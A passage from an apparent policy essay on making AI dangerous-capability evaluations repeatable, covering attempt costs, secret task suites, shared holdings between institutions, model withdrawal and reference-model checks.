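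The four sets of 100 attempts in the example would cost $34,000 at AISI's estimate of $85 per attempt on "The Last Ones". That is much less than the few million dollars METR envisages for a full evaluation of a leading model. Time can be a bigger problem. A laboratory would need to run at least three copies of the range in parallel to finish 100 attempts as long as those on Zero Energy within 20 business days. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. If a laboratory can't afford enough attempts to clear an agent, the standard should let it report the test as inconclusive.

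Secret tasks are harder to reconcile with repetition. Once developers have seen a task, they may train on it, deliberately or by accident. A benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that the data company Scale AI built with the US government illustrates the precaution. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's head of policy explains that the questions are held back because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. (CAISSI is the new name of CAISI.)

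One solution is for the institution that holds the tasks to run the tests itself. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that a programme NIST announced in July 2026 will test models on hidden data with common metrics, beginning with models that process images and text. Every model is then tested on the same secret tasks. But if only one institution holds the tasks, no one else can check its environment or grader for faults. For a dangerous-capability suite, a second institution should therefore hold a complete copy under the same security rules.

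If two institutions cannot use the same task suite, they can build separate suites to the same specification. The tolerance then also has to cover differences in the choice of tasks. In the 40-task example, five-run averages on the same suite should agree within 7 points, but averages on two suites from the same population may differ by about 15.

A model's developer may withdraw it before anyone has repeated the test. The simplest protection is to have a second laboratory test the model during the same period as the first. A standard can also require the developer to preserve the checkpoint for a set time and reopen access if a result is disputed. If the developer withdraws the model before a second laboratory has tested it, the report should describe the result as unrepeated.

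Laboratories can still check the rest of the measuring system. METR recommends running the whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, and comparing the score with the expected one. A closed model is a poor long-term reference because its provider can withdraw it too. Every laboratory can run a model with published weights and keep using it for years. If two laboratories get similar scores on that model but different scores on a closed one, they should first check whether the provider gave them the same checkpoint and settings.
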